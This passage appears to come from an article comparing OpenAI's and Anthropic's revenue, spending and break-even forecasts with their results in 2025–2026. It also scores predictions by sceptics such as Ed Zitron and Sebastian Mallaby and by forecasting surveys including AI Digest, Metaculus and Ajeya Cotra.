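Altman hinted in November 2025 that OpenAI's revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027, a forecast that can't be tested yet. OpenAI's own plan at the time projected $60 billion, but the company has since adopted a target close to Altman's figure.

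### Anthropic's revenue and break-even forecasts

Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 missed by much more. Epoch AI cites reports that the company expected its revenue to grow fourfold at most, to about $18 billion. It is on course for about $54 billion, three times as much. If the forecast referred to run-rate revenue, its upper limit was $36 billion at the end of 2026, and Sacra's estimate for October was already $80 billion. Even the top of the $20–50 billion range that Dario Amodei gave in December 2025 now looks too low.

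The company also expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, according to the investor figures Smith relays. Instead it generated cash in the first half of the year, and 杨 reports that it generated another $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

Anthropic still spent more than planned. Its planned revenue of $18 billion and cash burn of $6 billion implied spending of $24 billion for the whole year. By the end of September, it had already incurred about $29 billion of operating costs, excluding share-based pay and donation matching.

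| Forecast → result, $ billion | Revenue | Implied cash spending | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025, forecast early that year | 12.7 → 13.1 | 19.7 → 21.1 | 7 → 8 |
| OpenAI in 2026, forecast in February | 30 → about 35 | 55 → about 80 | 25 → about 45 |
| Anthropic in 2026, forecast by early that year | at most 18 → about 54 | at most 24 → about 29 by September | at most 6 → cash-positive so far |

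OpenAI and Anthropic both underestimated their revenue growth and their spending. OpenAI burned more cash than it expected because it underestimated spending by more than revenue. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its forecast by more than its spending did, so it burned less cash than expected.

In June 2025, Anthropic said it was on track to become profitable in 2027 (Fortune, 2025), but by November its forecast was 2028. It has already broken even on cash, earlier than that forecast, but has not yet made an operating profit over a full year. OpenAI's expected break-even date moved from 2029 in the early 2025 forecast to 2030 in the next two.

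Epoch AI's trend forecast also underestimated Anthropic, even though it assumed that Anthropic would grow tenfold a year. It projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August 2026, when each would have a run-rate of about $43 billion. The 90% range for the date was February 2026 to April 2027, and Anthropic's recognised revenue passed OpenAI's within that range, in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of July, Anthropic's run-rate was about $65 billion. You and Bye put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August, close to the forecast.

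### The sceptics' predictions

Ed Zitron's best prediction was in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), where he wrote that OpenAI needed at least $5 billion of new capital a year and would have to raise more than any start-up in history (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *How Does OpenAI Survive*, 2024). OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October, which Zitron called the largest venture-backed round ever in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, and $122 billion in March 2026. His $5 billion minimum was, if anything, too low, since OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026.

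Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* gives Zitron no credit for claiming that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Luu argues that this is nearly a tautology, because any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. That is a good reason not to count the claim as evidence that OpenAI will fail. But the amount of money OpenAI would need was not obvious in 2024, and Zitron deserves credit for seeing it.

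Zitron's claims about weak growth have done badly. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, removed those that couldn't be tested, and found that the rest had generally been wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow and called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

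Zitron has also made mistakes in estimating current revenue. Luu cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee's finding that Zitron's spreadsheet put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion partly because it omitted some dates and counted others twice. Anthropic's later filings are consistent with about $4.5 billion.

In late 2025, Zitron published a post headlined *OpenAI Needs $400B In The Next 12 Months*, according to a Hacker News thread about it. OpenAI has since raised about a third of that amount, and 杨 reports that it still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026. The headline therefore overstated how much money OpenAI itself needed, though its partners have also been raising money to build data centres.

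Zitron also repeatedly said that OpenAI lost money on its typical customer. The newsletter Obsolete argued in July 2026 that the data had disproved this, and that Zitron had since changed his argument by counting training costs in gross margin. OpenAI's 2025 accounts support Obsolete on the first point, because revenue exceeded inference costs even with free users included.

The commentator Sebastian Mallaby predicted in January 2026 that OpenAI could run out of money "over the next 18 months" (Tangermann, *Financial Expert Says OpenAI Is on the Verge of Running Out*), or by mid-2027 (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*). That deadline hasn't passed, but the prediction will almost certainly be wrong, because to run out by then OpenAI would have to burn cash about three times as fast as it expects.

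Mallaby's arithmetic was still reasonable. OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion in cash. Without new funding, that would have lasted until the spring of 2027 on the company's own February forecast, or until around the end of November 2026 at the burn it now expects. The prediction failed because investors supplied another $122 billion.

| Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zitron, 2024: OpenAI will need record fundraising, at least $5 billion a year | From 2024 | Right |
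| Zitron, 2024: big technology companies can no longer grow | No date | Wrong so far |
| Zitron, 2025: 500 million Gemini users is unrealistic | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Zitron, 2025: OpenAI needs $400 billion in a year | Late 2026 | Wrong for OpenAI's own funding |
| Mallaby, 2026: OpenAI could run out of money | Mid-2027 | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| Gary Marcus, 2026: Anthropic won't come close to $190–200 billion | 2028 | Not yet due |
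| Ranjan Roy: OpenAI's 2030 revenue forecast is impossible | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Zitron, 2026: OpenAI will run out of money "at some point" | No date | Can't be scored |

The last claim comes from an interview in the Miami Herald. Predictions that AI prices will have to rise also often lack a date. Axios told readers not to get used to cheap AI, but both labs cut prices in 2026. Anthropic did tighten its usage limits that spring, so some subscribers got less for the same fee.

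Scepticism about optimistic outside forecasts has also proved only partly right so far. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called that scenario's forecast of $140 billion in revenue for the leading lab in 2027 implausible, partly because OpenAI's 2025 plan projected only $125 billion for 2029. The forecast isn't due yet, but OpenAI now projects $105 billion for 2027, and Anthropic's estimated run-rate in October 2026 was $80 billion, so the 2025 plan was a poor guide to what was plausible. The scenario was too optimistic about the technology, however. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace.

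### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Independent forecasters underestimated revenue as well. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and the group's median forecasts for AI's scores on technical tests were mostly close to the actual scores.

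About half of the forecasters' revenue error came from the starting figure. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct one. The rest of the error arose because revenue actually grew almost 4.8-fold.

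| Forecast of annualised revenue | Median, $ billion | Outcome, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Metaculus: the same question | 15.7 | 30.4 |
| Cotra: the same question | 17 | 30.4 |
| Cotra: the same three labs, end of 2026 | 110 | About 130 so far, without xAI |
| FutureSearch: OpenAI, mid-2027 | 39 | About 50 in November 2026 |

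The forecasting site Metaculus posed the survey's question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024). Its early median came from only seven forecasters, who put the middle half of the probability between $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion. The result fell just outside that range. A later Metaculus estimate of $29.8 billion, from 13 forecasters, was very accurate, but forecasters could update until the last day of 2025, when most of the answer was already public.

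The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey, wrote of having "completely bombed" its revenue question. Cotra had initially read it as asking for the year's total revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. But like other respondents, Cotra seems to have multiplied the survey's baseline by an expected growth rate, so the misreading probably made little difference.

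Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of $60–300 billion. Adding Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic to OpenAI's flat $50 billion gives $130 billion, which is above the median but well inside the range. Cotra appears to have corrected for the earlier miss without overcorrecting.

Extrapolating the growth from the first part of 2026 would have produced a worse forecast. You and Bye calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing 7.5-fold a year in that period. At that pace, it would have risen from $105 billion in August to more than $170 billion by the end of November. You and Bye didn't predict this increase, and noted that growth might already be slowing.

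Two more sets of forecasts can't be checked yet. AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it in late January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Metaculus has also asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have at least $100 billion of revenue in 2027, and at one point its forecasters put the chance at 55%. OpenAI will reach that threshold if it meets its current target.

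### What two companies' records can show

The forecasts above are not all independent tests. You and Bye suspect that much of the acceleration in 2026 came from coding agents becoming good enough for wide use around the end of 2025. If so, Anthropic's forecasts, Epoch AI's trend and OpenAI's plans for 2026 were too low largely for the same reason. A forecaster who now raises every revenue projection to correct for past caution would be assuming another surprise of the same kind.

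The choice of companies also makes optimistic forecasts look more accurate. People study OpenAI and Anthropic because their revenue grew so quickly. You and Bye report that every other company devoted to developing models had a run-rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Including those companies' early plans might reveal many more forecasts that were too high.

OpenAI's past forecasts give a rough guide to how far off its one-year forecasts of cash burn can be. It burned about 14% more in 2025 than it had forecast early that year, and it will burn about 80% more in 2026 than it forecast that February. With errors of the same size, the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027 would become $46 billion or $72 billion. Two observations are too few to establish a reliable range, and OpenAI made the 2027 forecast after its revenue had stopped growing, unlike the earlier two.

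No long-range forecast from either lab has reached its target year. The longest forecast that can be checked so far is OpenAI's early 2025 forecast for 2026. It looked less than two years ahead and was wrong by a factor of more than five. The forecasts that matter most to the companies' valuations, and to their critics, are for 2028 and later.
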